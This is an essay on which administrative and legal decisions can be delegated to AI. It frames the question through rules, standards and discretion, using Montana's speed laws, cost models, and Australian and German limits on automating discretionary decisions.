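# Which decisions can be delegated to AI: rules, standards and discretion

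## Rules, standards and discretion

Legal theorists divide the norms that govern decisions into rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because drivers can learn what it requires before they set out. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a police officer, judge or jury decides afterwards what speed was reasonable. Governments use both forms widely. One welfare programme pays everyone whose monthly income is below a fixed sum, while another pays people whom a caseworker finds to be in need.

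Many laws and proposals now use the old distinction between rules, standards and discretion to settle which decisions an artificial intelligence (AI) system may take in place of an official. They let the system decide rule-bound and simple cases and leave discretionary and complex ones to people. "Delegation" here means letting the system take the decision, so an official who has AI draft or check a decision, and then makes it, has not delegated it.

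The proposal is probably sound for many decisions. But it relies on terms that lawyers and philosophers have argued over for decades, and it conflates several distinctions.

### A speed limit without a number

Montana has regulated driving speed with both a rule and a standard. In the mid-1990s its statute set a standard, requiring motorists to drive at a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the grade and width of the road, its surface and the view ahead. On a Sunday morning in March 1996, highway patrolman Kenneth Breidenbach followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and wrote him a ticket. Two juries convicted Stanko, but the Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the source of these facts.

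Nobody disputed that Stanko had driven at 85 miles per hour. The road was dry and almost empty, and the light was good, but the road was also narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and an occasional frost heave. Breidenbach thought 85 unsafe there but offered no opinion on what speed would have been safe. "I cannot give you a number," Montana's Attorney General told the judges, and he conceded that the roughly 190 officers on the road had no specific guidelines on when a speed became unlawful. The court struck down that part of the statute as too vague to support a criminal charge. By 1999 legislators had written numbers into the law. *Speed restrictions* (1999), in the Montana Code Annotated, set limits of 75 miles per hour on interstates outside urban areas, and 70 by day and 65 by night on most other roads, which would have put Stanko 15 miles per hour over the daytime limit.

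A machine could easily make this decision under the 1999 law, because a camera can measure a speed of 85 and compare it with the limit of 70. Under the earlier law, the camera could measure the speed just as well, but someone would still have to weigh how empty the road was against how narrow it was, and the statute set no weights for these factors.

A computer might well do that weighing better than a patrolman. The Montana Supreme Court thought that determining a reasonable speed on that stretch required calculating sight distances and stopping distances, work that highway engineers normally do. But the judges cared most that drivers could not know beforehand which speed was a crime, even if the officer was fully qualified to make the calculation. A more competent decision-maker, whether a person or a machine, does not solve that problem. Drivers need to be told the speed limit before they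 drive, and a machine that told them would be supplying a rule.

In "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard lawyer and economist, distinguished the two by when their content is fixed, and used this distinction to compare their costs. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while an adjudicator fixes the content of a standard when judging what they did. Complexity doesn't affect the classification, so a hundred-page tax table is a rule and the short instruction "drive reasonably" is a standard. A norm can also be partly a rule and partly a standard. If a court applying "drive reasonably" holds that 85 mph was too fast for a particular road on a dry morning, the next driver has part of a rule.

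Real norms mix rules and standards. Montana still has a general duty to drive at a speed that is reasonable and prudent for the conditions, according to *Montana's Speeding Laws and Ticket Penalties*, a guide for motorists, so a driver on an icy road can break the law while keeping under the limit. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *When local authorities may and shall alter limits* (2022), a local authority that investigates a road and finds its limit higher or lower than is "reasonable and safe" may, within bounds, set another. The driver then follows a rule that officials set by applying a standard. Legislators also revise limits, and the Code's *Speed restrictions* (2023) put the limit on rural interstates at 80 mph. Anyone who proposes that machines should apply the rules of the road has to say whether they mean enforcing the limit, judging whether a speed is reasonable for the conditions,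 or setting the limit itself.

### Settled cases and doubtful ones

A rule fixed in advance still leaves doubt about what it covers. The usual example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that bars vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words need a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate at all. Around this core is a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Nobody can deduce from the rule whether it covers these cases, so, in Hart's words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether "vehicle" includes the toy car.

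Hart was answering the American legal realists, who had stressed how often law fails to determine a result. According to the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2008), Hart believed that many realists had focused on difficult appeals and so underestimated how often the law settles everyday cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* adds that some realists were well aware that it does. The proposal to delegate simple cases depends on Hart being right, because there would be few such cases if the law failed to determine a result as often as the boldest realists thought.

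In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958) denied that words alone could mark out a rule's core of clear cases. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. Fuller argued that everyday cases only seem to require no thought about the rule's purpose. We know at once that a noisy car must stay out because it threatens both quiet and the safety of pedestrians.

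In another of Fuller's examples, a statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, with a fine of five dollars. Police arrest two men. The first is a passenger waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, who is sitting upright and snoring gently. The second has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the statute applies only to the passenger. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the first would have betrayed the law, and he clearly expected the answer to be no. An automated system that detected sleep with perfect accuracy and applied the statute as written would fine the passenger every time.

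Schauer argues convincingly that Hart and Fuller were each partly right. Fuller was wrong about language. His truck is a problem for the rule only because the word "vehicle" covers trucks, whatever the rule's purpose; if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have seen a difficulty. But Fuller was right that clear words sometimes lead to a foolish result. A legal system can then let officials depart from the words. New York's highest court did so in 1889 in *Riggs v. Palmer*, when it stopped a young man from inheriting under the will of the grandfather he had killed, although both the majority and the dissent thought that the wording of the statute gave him the property. Or the system can accept an occasional bad result in order to deny judges, bureaucrats and police officers the power to rewrite rules. Hart later conceded that a legal system could define a rule's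 core by purpose instead of wording. Whether a case counts as simple therefore depends partly on a policy about exceptions, which cannot be found in the text of the rule.

Some norms have little or no core of clear cases. Schauer describes them as "penumbra all the way through", and his examples include the "best interests" of a child in a custody case and Montana's reasonable speed requirement. He distinguishes this vagueness from open texture, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term for the possibility that even a precise term will become vague when something unforeseen happens. J. L. Austin's example was a bird that meets every known criterion for a goldfinch and then explodes. Careful drafting can shrink a penumbra but can't anticipate every case, so a list of simple cases drawn up in advance is never entirely safe.

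### Rules that miss their purpose

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, traced cases like the sleeping passenger to the nature of rules rather than to drafting mistakes. A rule is a generalisation that stands in for some purpose. Lawmakers who want responsible drivers set a minimum age of sixteen, which excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers cases that its purpose does not, and under-inclusive because it misses cases that its purpose covers. "No dogs allowed" keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant but, read literally, allows a bear in. A speed limit of 70 catches a careful driver doing 75 on an empty, dry road. It misses a driver doing 65 on failing brakes, which is presumably one reason for keeping a general duty of care beside it.

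On Schauer's account, a generalisation works as a rule only to the extent that officials follow it even when it gives the worse result. Officials who drop it in those cases are using a rule of thumb, and Schauer calls this way of deciding particularistic. Between the two he places people who look for the best decision in each case but count the value of having a rule among their reasons. He regards all of these as points on a continuum. Kaplow's test is when the content was fixed, while Schauer's is how firmly officials then follow it. A speed limit of 70 that patrolmen waive for every careful driver is therefore a rule by Kaplow's test but barely one by Schauer's.

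Software that compares a reading with a limit is about as rule-bound, in Schauer's sense, as a decision-maker can be. The same month of fines from a camera can therefore contain no mistakes when judged against the rule and many when judged against the rule's purpose. A claim about the accuracy of an automated decision means little unless it specifies whether accuracy was measured against the rule or its purpose.

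Designers could instead let the machine make exceptions, which would give it real authority. Schauer imagines a police officer who may cite all drivers who exceed 55 miles per hour, and no others. She determines how fast they were going, but may not choose the limit or excuse anyone who breaks it. Exempting a guide dog from a no-dogs rule seems to him a smaller assertion of power than extending the rule to bears and pigs, though he acknowledges that the comparison depends on whether one fears wrongful action by officials more than wrongful inaction. A legislature that feared wrongful action more could let a machine waive fines but forbid it to impose any that the rule's wording did not support.

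### Three things called discretion

If the same officer's superiors told her only to "ensure safe driving", lawyers would say she had discretion. The word has at least three meanings, which Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford and best-known critic, distinguished in "The Model of Rules" (1967).

"Discretion" can mean that applying a norm takes judgement. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to judge who they are, because he cannot simply count experience. It can also mean that an official has the final word, as when a baseball umpire calls a runner out at second base and the head umpire has no power to substitute another call. In a third sense, it means that no standard from above binds the choice, as when the sergeant may take any five men he likes. Critics can still call his choice stupid or spiteful, but they cannot say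 that he disobeyed. Dworkin used the distinction to attack Hart, arguing that judges in hard cases lack this third kind of discretion because legal principles still bind them, such as the principle in *Riggs* that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Philosophers still dispute the attack, but the distinction is useful either way. The clearest usage keeps "discretion" for authority to choose among outcomes that a norm leaves open, and "judgement" for what the sergeant needs when he assesses experience.

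Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, argued that the vagueness of legal standards can make them easier to automate, contrary to the conventional view that standards are hard to translate into code. His example was the test of the reasonably prudent person, which American juries use to decide whether somebody was negligent. Lawyers have read that test in several ways, some of which resemble rules. One reading equates prudent conduct with average conduct, which a computer can estimate from data. Sheppard expected supporters of automation to favour such formulas because they take few resources to implement, even when few lawyers accept them, and expected better technology to make the mainstream readings practical again. Language models accept a standard in ordinary words, which removes much of the need for a formula, but how well they apply the standard remains an open question.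 Where designers do settle on average conduct, they exercise the judgement themselves by replacing the standard with a rule, and the machine exercises none.

A device needs no ability to decide well to have the final word. In Sheppard's deliberately absurd example, we already have the technology to settle every lawsuit by spinning a wheel of fortune, and only our unwillingness to accept the results prevents it. A legislature can make any device's decisions final by abolishing appeals, however well or badly the device decides. It can also leave an excellent machine's decisions open to appeal. Even where appeals are allowed, a poor machine's decisions become final in practice if the people affected never appeal.

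Unbound choice is a different case. A machine can pick five men, but so can a lottery, and to do better than a lottery the machine needs an aim. Once somebody writes that aim down, it binds the machine, and the discretion passes to the writer. That may be acceptable, since an agency could choose its priorities openly for ten thousand cases at once, but it differs from what legislators arranged when they left each choice to a named official who would answer for it. A language model without a stated aim would choose according to whatever dispositions its training happened to leave in it, and it is hard to see why a legislature would want those to govern.

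Lawyers who oppose automated judging often have the hardest cases in mind. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, wrote about appeal courts in common-law countries and argued that enthusiasts who promise certainty and determinacy in hard cases misunderstand what such courts do. He thought their proposals would replace adjudication rather than improve it, and would be "not a game-changing intervention, but a game-ending one". Making the machines more accurate does not answer this objection, because it concerns what adjudication is. But the objection covers only hard cases in Lucy's sense, which exclude speeding tickets and most claims for benefits. Sheppard raises a concern that extends to more ordinary cases. Jurors who apply the reasonableness test take part in governing, and replacing them with a machine would end that participation however well it decided.

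### Form, difficulty, facts and stakes

A decision can be governed by a rule and still be difficult. The phrase "simple, rule-based decisions", common in proposals for delegation, conflates four things that vary independently: the form of the norm, the difficulty of the case, the certainty of the facts and the size of the stakes.

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided, whereas difficulty is a property of the individual case. A case is simple when the correct outcome follows from the norm and the available facts without judgement, and complex when somebody has to exercise judgement about the norm, the facts or an exception. A rule can produce a complex case, as the truck on its pedestal shows. Under a standard requiring reasonable speed, driving at 120 miles per hour in fog on bald tyres is a simple case, so Schauer may go too far when he suggests that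 such a law might have no clear applications. The Montana Supreme Court held only that the statute did not prohibit Stanko's driving clearly enough to bar his challenge, so the statute could still have clearly prohibited other driving.

Facts can be certain while the norm stays open, as in Stanko's case. Uncertain facts do not always make a case difficult. If one radar gun reads 85 and another reads 95, the driver has broken a limit of 70 either way. Uncertainty matters when the outcome depends on it, and under rules it often does. Schauer observed that officials who apply rules that determine outcomes spend most of their effort on finding the facts. Writing a rule thus removes much of the work of interpretation but leaves the work of finding out what happened, which can be harder. The stakes affect how serious a mistake is, and so how sure anyone ought to be before leaving the decision to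 a machine, but not which outcome is correct. A speeding ticket in Montana generally costs between $20 and $200, according to *Montana's Speeding Laws and Ticket Penalties*.

Suppose a housing statute lets a landlord recover a flat once the tenant owes two full months' rent. This is a rule, and both sides agree on what it means. The landlord's ledger shows two months unpaid, but the tenant says she paid one of them in cash and names a neighbour who watched her do it. The decision depends on whom to believe, and if the decision-maker wrongly believes the landlord, the tenant loses her home. A law that gave machines every rule-based decision would give them this one, yet it would reserve for a human the question of whether Rudy Stanko was driving too fast at an undisputed 85 miles per hour.

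## What it costs to decide by rule or by standard, and how AI changes it

Montana's legislators did little work when they told motorists to drive at a reasonable speed, because they left patrol officers, juries and judges to decide what was reasonable. When they later wrote numeric speed limits into the law, they did more of that work themselves, once and in advance. Kaplow analyzed this shift of work in a 1992 article, asking when it is worth settling a law's content beforehand and when it takes less work to wait for a case.

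Writing a rule usually costs more than writing a standard. A legislature has to study roads, traffic and accidents to set a sensible speed limit, but it can require a "reasonable and proper" speed without that research. People who want to comply can look up a rule, but under a standard they or their lawyers have to predict what an official will decide later, which costs more and often produces a worse answer. Applying a standard also costs more, because the official has to decide what it requires as well as what happened.

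Kaplow added a fourth cost, the harm from errors. Officials make some of these errors. Other people make them too, when they misread a norm beforehand and either do something harmful or give up something harmless out of caution. Rules are easier to learn, so more people learn them, and Kaplow thought behaviour might therefore follow lawmakers' wishes more closely.

He was less impressed by the familiar complaint that rules fit their purposes badly, because people who make it tend to compare a simple rule with a complex standard. Lawmakers can write as many exceptions into a rule as they like, and a court can apply a standard crudely. Rules fit badly because lawmakers leave out detail, which they do largely to avoid the expense of adding it.

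The cost of writing a norm arises once, while the other costs recur each time it applies. Kaplow therefore put most weight on how often a norm would apply. Thousands of drivers face much the same choice on the same road every day, so it is worth working out a specific speed limit. When cases are rare and varied, he favoured a standard, because lawmakers who tried to foresee every contingency would mostly write provisions that nobody ever used.

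### The break-even point

An invented example shows how the number of cases settles the matter. Suppose an agency can write a rule for $100,000 and apply it for $10 a case, or write a standard for $20,000 and apply it for $50 a case. For 1,000 cases the rule costs $110,000 in all and the standard $70,000. For 5,000 cases the rule costs $150,000 and the standard $270,000. To find where they cross, divide the extra cost of writing the rule by what the rule saves on each case:

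break-even number of cases = (100,000 − 20,000) ÷ (50 − 10) = 2,000

If AI cuts the cost of applying the standard to $15 a case, the rule saves only $5 a case, and the break-even point rises to $80,000 ÷ $5, or 16,000 cases. For an agency that expects 10,000 cases, writing the rule would have saved $320,000 before AI but would now add $30,000 to its total costs.

But AI can also help officials write and apply rules, which favors rules over standards. The table, whose figures are also invented, starts from the original example and changes one or two costs at a time.

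| What AI does | Rule: to write / per case | Standard: to write / per case | Rule is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 / $10 | $20,000 / $50 | 2,000 cases |
| Applies the standard | $100,000 / $10 | $20,000 / $15 | 16,000 cases |
| Applies the standard and the rule | $100,000 / $2 | $20,000 / $15 | about 6,150 cases |
| Applies the standard and helps write the rule | $40,000 / $10 | $20,000 / $15 | 4,000 cases |

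The break-even point is higher in every row with AI than it was without AI, but this result depends on the figures chosen. If AI made rules much cheaper to write but did little to reduce the cost of judging cases, the break-even point would fall.

### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is probably the cost to the public of learning the norm. Officials judge only the cases that reach them, but everyone who might break the norm has to know what it requires. Suppose the agency judges 1,000 cases but 100,000 people have to learn the norm, and learning the standard costs each of them 50 cents more than learning the rule. That adds $50,000 to the cost of the standard, which more than cancels its $40,000 advantage. An agency that counts only its own costs will therefore choose standards too often.

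The example also leaves out the cost of buying or building the AI system, testing it and continuing to test it. If that costs $30,000, the agency needs about 860 cases before the AI is cheaper than officials applying the same standard. Small agencies with a few hundred cases a year might wait some time to save money.

The cost per case also changes over time. Each court ruling on a standard makes the next similar case cheaper to decide. Rules go out of date, and an agency that has to rewrite its rule every year needs enough cases each year to justify the expense. The number of cases may rise when it becomes cheaper to file and fight them, as a later section explains.

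*Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert 2021) shows that people may keep obeying a standard that the state can't afford to enforce, because they are less sure whether it is being enforced than they would be with a rule. A driver who passes a patrol car at 85 in a 70 zone and isn't stopped learns that the police are probably not enforcing the limit. If the law instead requires people to drive reasonably, the same driver learns less, because the officer may have thought 85 was reasonable. A poor state may therefore get more out of a standard than the costs of writing laws and judging cases suggest. If cheap AI let the state pursue every violation, this advantage would disappear.

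### A speed limit for one driver

If rules are crude because writing detailed ones takes a lot of work, making detail easier to produce should make them less crude. The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted a new form of law, the "micro-directive", that would combine the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. The legislature would state a goal, machines would turn it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, and a device would give each person the command that fitted their situation before they acted. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, quotes their example of a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The limit might appear on the driver's dashboard and change with the conditions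 without anyone amending the statute.

The driver would get a number, as she does under a rule, and the number would depend on the rain, as a judge's decision would under a standard. Modest versions of this already exist. Eliot also quotes the legal scholars McGinnis and Wasick on "dynamic rules", such as American income tax brackets. During the 1970s, inflation kept pushing taxpayers into higher brackets without making them richer, and Congress had to keep changing the brackets. A 1981 statute ended the need for these changes by tying the brackets to inflation.

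Indexing the brackets was easy in one respect, because legislators knew what they wanted to hold constant and had a statistic that measured it. Setting speed limits is harder because safety conflicts with short journey times. A machine instructed only to minimise road deaths would set every limit at zero. Somebody has to decide how many minutes of other people's time justify a small additional risk of killing someone, and how to weigh fuel and pollution as well.

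Casey and Niblett leave the choice of goals to people. In the passages that Eliot reproduces, they compare lawmakers to passengers in a self-driving car, who choose the destination and leave the route to the machine. But choosing a law's goal is harder than choosing a destination, because the goal of a traffic law is a set of weights, and legislators can often pass a law only because they never have to state the weights. One who worries about commuters and another who worries about children walking to school can both vote for a speed limit of 40, though they might never agree on how many minutes of travel time an avoided injury is worth. If they don't set that number, the contractor who builds the system will have to, and will then hold the discretion that the legislature declined to use.

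In later work on private agreements, Casey and Niblett described contracts in which the parties set only broad objectives and software works out the specific terms when it is time to perform. The idea is easier to accept there than in the case of the driver on a rainy Tuesday, because the companies that sign such a contract chose the objective and could have refused, while the driver had no such choice.

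Legislators could avoid stating a goal by having a machine find patterns in a court's past decisions and infer how the court would have decided a new case. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, call the results "adjudicative micro-directives". These might well make decisions more consistent, but the machine would also reproduce any prejudice the past judges shared. If it replaced judges altogether, it would have no new judges' decisions from which to learn that attitudes or circumstances had changed.

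Tailored limits would give drivers better notice than Montana's old statute did, because Stanko could have read his limit off the dashboard. But a driver would lose the ability to know her limit in advance, when she is deciding what time to leave for work. She may also find the number hard to dispute. If the system has recorded twelve years of experience when she has twenty, she can object only if she knows that experience counted and what figure the system used. Residents, journalists and lawyers can argue about whether an ordinary speed limit is too low because everyone who passes the sign sees the same number, but she may be the only person who ever got a limit of 51.2.

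Governments might not always want to give notice, either. A tax authority could commit itself to a formula but withhold the result until taxpayers had acted, so that they could not plan around it. The authority would be bound as if by a rule, while taxpayers would face the uncertainty of a standard. Casey and Niblett worried about a different extension, in which machines enforce the directive physically. In their example, the system switches off a surgeon's equipment when it classifies the operation as negligent. The surgeon then cannot go ahead and defend her choice afterwards, as she could if she had only received an instruction.

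### Where the aim itself is in dispute

Endicott and Yeung think that replacing general rules with personal directives would end law rather than create a new form of it. They want the state to treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and to act through officials who can give reasons and answer for what they do. A directive that nobody can explain, generated from patterns in a person's behavioural data, threatens both.

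Endicott and Yeung don't apply this across the board. A fixed blood alcohol limit for drivers gives the police something to measure and protects drivers from officers' whims, but some people under the limit drive badly and some over it drive competently. A system that assessed how each person was actually driving might serve the limit's purpose better, and they see no objection in principle, although they mention privacy. They take a similar view of driving tests. But they would not let the state replace the voting age with a machine's estimate of each citizen's competence to vote, because they think the right to vote comes with membership of the community and nobody should have to earn it by scoring well.

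Their other main example is inheritance. The law professors Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz had proposed that when people die without a will, the state should infer from their data how they would have wanted to divide their property. Endicott and Yeung reply that if the point of inheritance law is to satisfy the wishes of the dead, the state might as well overrule actual wills, since a machine's inference from recent data could match a person's latest wishes better than a will signed years ago. Most people would find that outrageous. Endicott and Yeung's explanation is that the law gives people a power to decide, and a good guess at what they would have decided can't replace it.

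That seems right about wills. It is less convincing against what Porat and Strahilevitz actually proposed, because a person who left no will made no decision for the machine to override, and the usual fixed order of spouse, children and parents is also the state's guess or choice. Still, the examples are evidence against sorting decisions by the form of the norm. Whether somebody is driving dangerously is a question under a standard, and these two critics of automation would let a machine answer it. The voting age is a plain rule that any computer can apply, but they object to letting a computer replace it with a more sophisticated test.

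### When the past is a poor guide

Casey and Niblett's prediction also depends on machines being able to identify which speed, or which bail decision, will best serve the goal. Fagan and Levmore (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, accepted that machine learning would favour finely tuned rules where measurement is easy and prediction accurate, but doubted that much of law meets those conditions. Machine learning finds regularities in past data, so it loses its advantage when the future differs from the past, particularly when new variables appear.

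Suppose a court uses a model fitted to ten years of records to predict which defendants will miss their hearings if released on bail. Then the court begins texting reminders, and defendants who would once have forgotten start turning up. The model has no variable for reminders, so it keeps recommending detention for people who would now attend. A judge who knows about the reminders can allow for them from the first day.

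Fagan and Levmore list other ways for measurement to go wrong. A model can overfit, matching accidents in the old data and then predicting new cases badly, or the data may omit something that mattered. They also warn of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. In an invented example, judges release 1,000 defendants under supervision, mostly high-risk, and 1,000 without it, mostly low-risk. Among low-risk defendants, 2 of the 100 under supervision miss court (2 per cent), against 36 of the other 900 (4 per cent). Among high-risk defendants, 270 of the 900 under supervision miss court (30 per cent), against 40 of the other 100 (40 per cent). Supervision helps both groups. But in the totals, 27 per cent of supervised defendants miss court and only about 8 per cent of the rest, so an analyst who looked only at the totals would advise the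 court to end supervision.

Where such problems are likely, Fagan and Levmore would trust AI and precise rules less and use looser standards instead. Lawmakers would sometimes overrule the machine, as judges overrule outdated precedents, and a person and a machine together could do better than the machine alone. They added that huge data sets are rare in law, so nobody should expect AI to outperform people there.

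That last point has lost some of its force since 2019. An official can now give a language model the standard in ordinary words, tell it about the text messages, and get an answer without first assembling thousands of similar cases. But language models are also trained on records of the past, and nobody can measure how well a model handles a new kind of case until some have arrived. The rest of the argument holds up better, except that an agency can now have a machine apply a loose standard, whereas in 2019 it was natural to assume a person would. So choosing a standard because the world is changing no longer guarantees that someone who notices the change will look at the case.

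### Fewer bright lines

If AI makes legal judgement cheaper, lawmakers might also give up some of the rules they already have. Abramowicz's *Law's Cost Disease* (2025) starts from the economist William Baumol's observation that labour-intensive services become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, because factories keep getting more efficient. Legal work has followed this pattern, and Abramowicz argues that arbitration, class actions and summary judgment (in which a court decides a case without a trial) are partly responses to its high price. If AI lowered legal costs enough, lawmakers could relax bright-line rules and rely more on standards to make the legal system more nuanced.

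A welfare programme that pays everyone below a fixed income could, on this view, go back to assessing who is in need. The agency may have used an income cutoff because that was all it could afford to check, not because anyone thought it fair. Abramowicz makes the forecast conditional. Trials with live witnesses may be hard to automate, as classroom teaching has been, and the public may insist on human judges however good the machines become. If legal work improves more slowly than the rest of the economy, its relative price will keep rising and push courts towards firmer rules. Standards also become cheaper when judges use AI to get through the papers faster and still decide for themselves, so the argument doesn't require anyone to delegate a decision.

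Standards would also gain if people could more easily learn what they require. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that automated legal search is making this possible, and that with perfect, free search the law could be "both flexible and instantly discoverable". But search can only find what someone has already decided, and Montana's patrol officers had no specific guidelines. A language model would still have given Stanko a number, though a prediction that 85 mph was reasonable would not have bound the officer who pulled him over. Unless the state agrees to honour the model's answer, the driver bears the risk that it is wrong.

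Scholars have made opposite forecasts from the same fall in costs. Casey and Niblett expected ever finer instructions because they thought mainly about the cost of working out detail in advance. Abramowicz expected a move towards standards because he was thinking about the cost of judging cases afterwards. AI is probably lowering both costs. Where legislators disagree about aims, the move towards standards seems more likely, because they can pass a standard without settling the disagreement but would have to settle it before programming a tailored speed limit.

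Either way, the cost argument for confining machines to rules is weaker than it was. When only people could apply a standard, an agency with many cases had good reason to write a rule and automate it. If a machine can apply the standard for $15 a case, the agency has much less reason to accept a crude rule. But the $15 doesn't include the harm from wrong decisions. In the invented example, the machine saves $35 on each case that an official would otherwise have judged. If a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm, that saving disappears once the machine makes 3.5 more mistakes per 100 cases than the official. Mistakes can also cancel the rule's advantage over the machine, which is only $5 a case. If the rule produces one more wrong result per 200 cases than the machine, at the same $1,000 each, it costs more overall however many cases there are.

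## Laws that permit automation only where there is no discretion

Some governments let a machine decide only where the law leaves no discretion. This limit applies however cheap or accurate the machine is, so it rules out some automation that an agency would allow if it looked only at costs and mistakes.

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, made an influential case for such a limit in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She was writing about conventional software, such as the systems that decided claims for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Such software fixes an outcome in advance for every set of facts it can accept. Citron concluded that an agency chooses to govern by rules whenever it automates a policy, even if the policy began as a standard.

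Citron thought that agencies deciding what to automate could often recognise discretion from a law's wording. A provision that a "decision maker may" do something indicates that a person should decide. Vague terms also imply discretion when they make officials balance conflicting norms that are hard to weigh precisely. Citron would also keep people in charge of any policy that lets applicants plead extenuating circumstances, because programmers cannot anticipate what the applicants will say. Automation is more attractive where consistency matters more than flexibility, or where officials' prejudices are a bigger danger than their tendency to trust computers.

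She feared that agencies, left to themselves, would decide what to automate by convenience and adopt crude policies because they were easy to code. She also feared that programmers would change policies while translating them into code, and that neither claimants nor courts could see the changes. Even a hearing officer with the power to decide a Medicaid case afresh could not check its facts if caseworkers had typed in their conclusions and kept no record of what the claimant had told them.

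One objection to keeping human discretion is that some officials are prejudiced. To limit the effect of prejudice, Citron proposed software that lists the factors to consider and requires officials to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor.

Citron wrote that agencies should not automate standards and that policies requiring human discretion cannot be automated. The second claim is out of date, because language models can respond to an excuse that no programmer foresaw. The first claim may still be right, but it now needs an argument that applies even to a machine that can read the excuse.

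### Australia's principles

Australian officials had reached a similar view four years before Citron. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which reported to the Attorney-General, set out 27 principles for automated assistance in government decisions. *Computer says no* (2017) counts the Council among the first bodies of its kind to consider the subject. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for government agencies, restates the Council's view that systems that make decisions, rather than help officials make them, are generally suitable only where there is no discretion.

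The reasons come from administrative law. An official who has discretion must use it. If the official applies a fixed policy to everyone without considering why a case might be different, this "fetters" the discretion, and a court can set the decision aside. Suppose a statute says that the Secretary of a department may refuse a taxi licence to someone with a criminal record. Software that refused every such applicant would fetter that discretion. The guide also warns that automated systems may produce irrational outcomes, overlook relevant considerations or take irrelevant ones into account.

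A language model could in principle avoid fettering discretion, because it can read an applicant's explanation and depart from the usual result. But it is unsettled whether Australian law would accept its decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that the courts have given no definitive guidance on whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and tells agencies to avoid automating discretions until they get independent legal advice.

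The guide defines discretion broadly, to include choices among several options, powers that an official "may" use, broad judgements such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person", and provisions that require an official to be satisfied that some condition is met. That last category could cover a great deal, including simple questions of fact. A pension statute might say "where the Secretary is satisfied that the applicant is 67", even though the only issue is the applicant's age, which a birth certificate shows. If a test relies on such phrases, what a machine may decide depends partly on how the drafter chose to word the statute.

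The 2004 principles were advice, but Australia also has a legal requirement. A system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express authority in that legislation, according to the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills. Parliament therefore chooses which decisions a machine may make. An agency that wants to automate a judgement should first take advice from the Attorney-General's Department, and Senate committees then examine whether the bill would let a machine make discretionary or evaluative decisions. OPC's examples of judgement include deciding whether to start an investigation and whether a person has made reasonable efforts. Parliament can still allow a machine to make such decisions, but these steps ensure that somebody notices and has to defend the choice.

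The same guidance tells drafters to name a human, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of a department. The statute then treats the computer's decisions as that person's own. OPC's drafting direction *Automated decision making* (2025) adds that whoever arranges for the system must usually take reasonable steps to ensure it makes only decisions a person could validly have made. Claimants therefore have someone to hold responsible. But a department head who has nominally taken 100,000 decisions has read almost none of them, and so can answer for the system as a whole but cannot explain why it refused a particular claimant.

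On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also require that people be able to override high-risk systems.

### Germany's narrower test

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, governs the full automation of administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases, such as permits or demands for payment. An authority may issue one entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

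*Ermessen* is discretion over the outcome. If the law says that an authority may order the owner of an illegal building to demolish it, officials can choose whether to give the order. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is officials' latitude in judging whether somebody meets a vague condition for a decision, and the courts largely accept their judgment. The usual examples are marks in state examinations and appraisals of civil servants.

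German courts recognise such margins only in exceptional cases. Normally they decide for themselves what a vague term means and whether the facts fit it. Under German trade law, for example, an authority must close a business if its owner is "unreliable" and the closure is necessary to protect the public or the staff. Deciding whether someone is unreliable takes judgement, but a court can redo the whole assessment, so on the orthodox view the authority has no margin. Read literally, section 35a would therefore not stop the legislature from automating both the finding that an owner is unreliable and the order to close the business.

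The German test thus differs from Citron's. In Dworkin's terms, it reserves for people the decisions in which officials have a free choice or the final word, but not every decision that takes judgement. This makes some sense because a judge can review the machine's assessment of the shopkeeper in full and correct it, whereas a court that mostly defers to an examiner's mark would have to defer to a machine's. However, the review protects the shopkeeper only if he or she is willing to sue.

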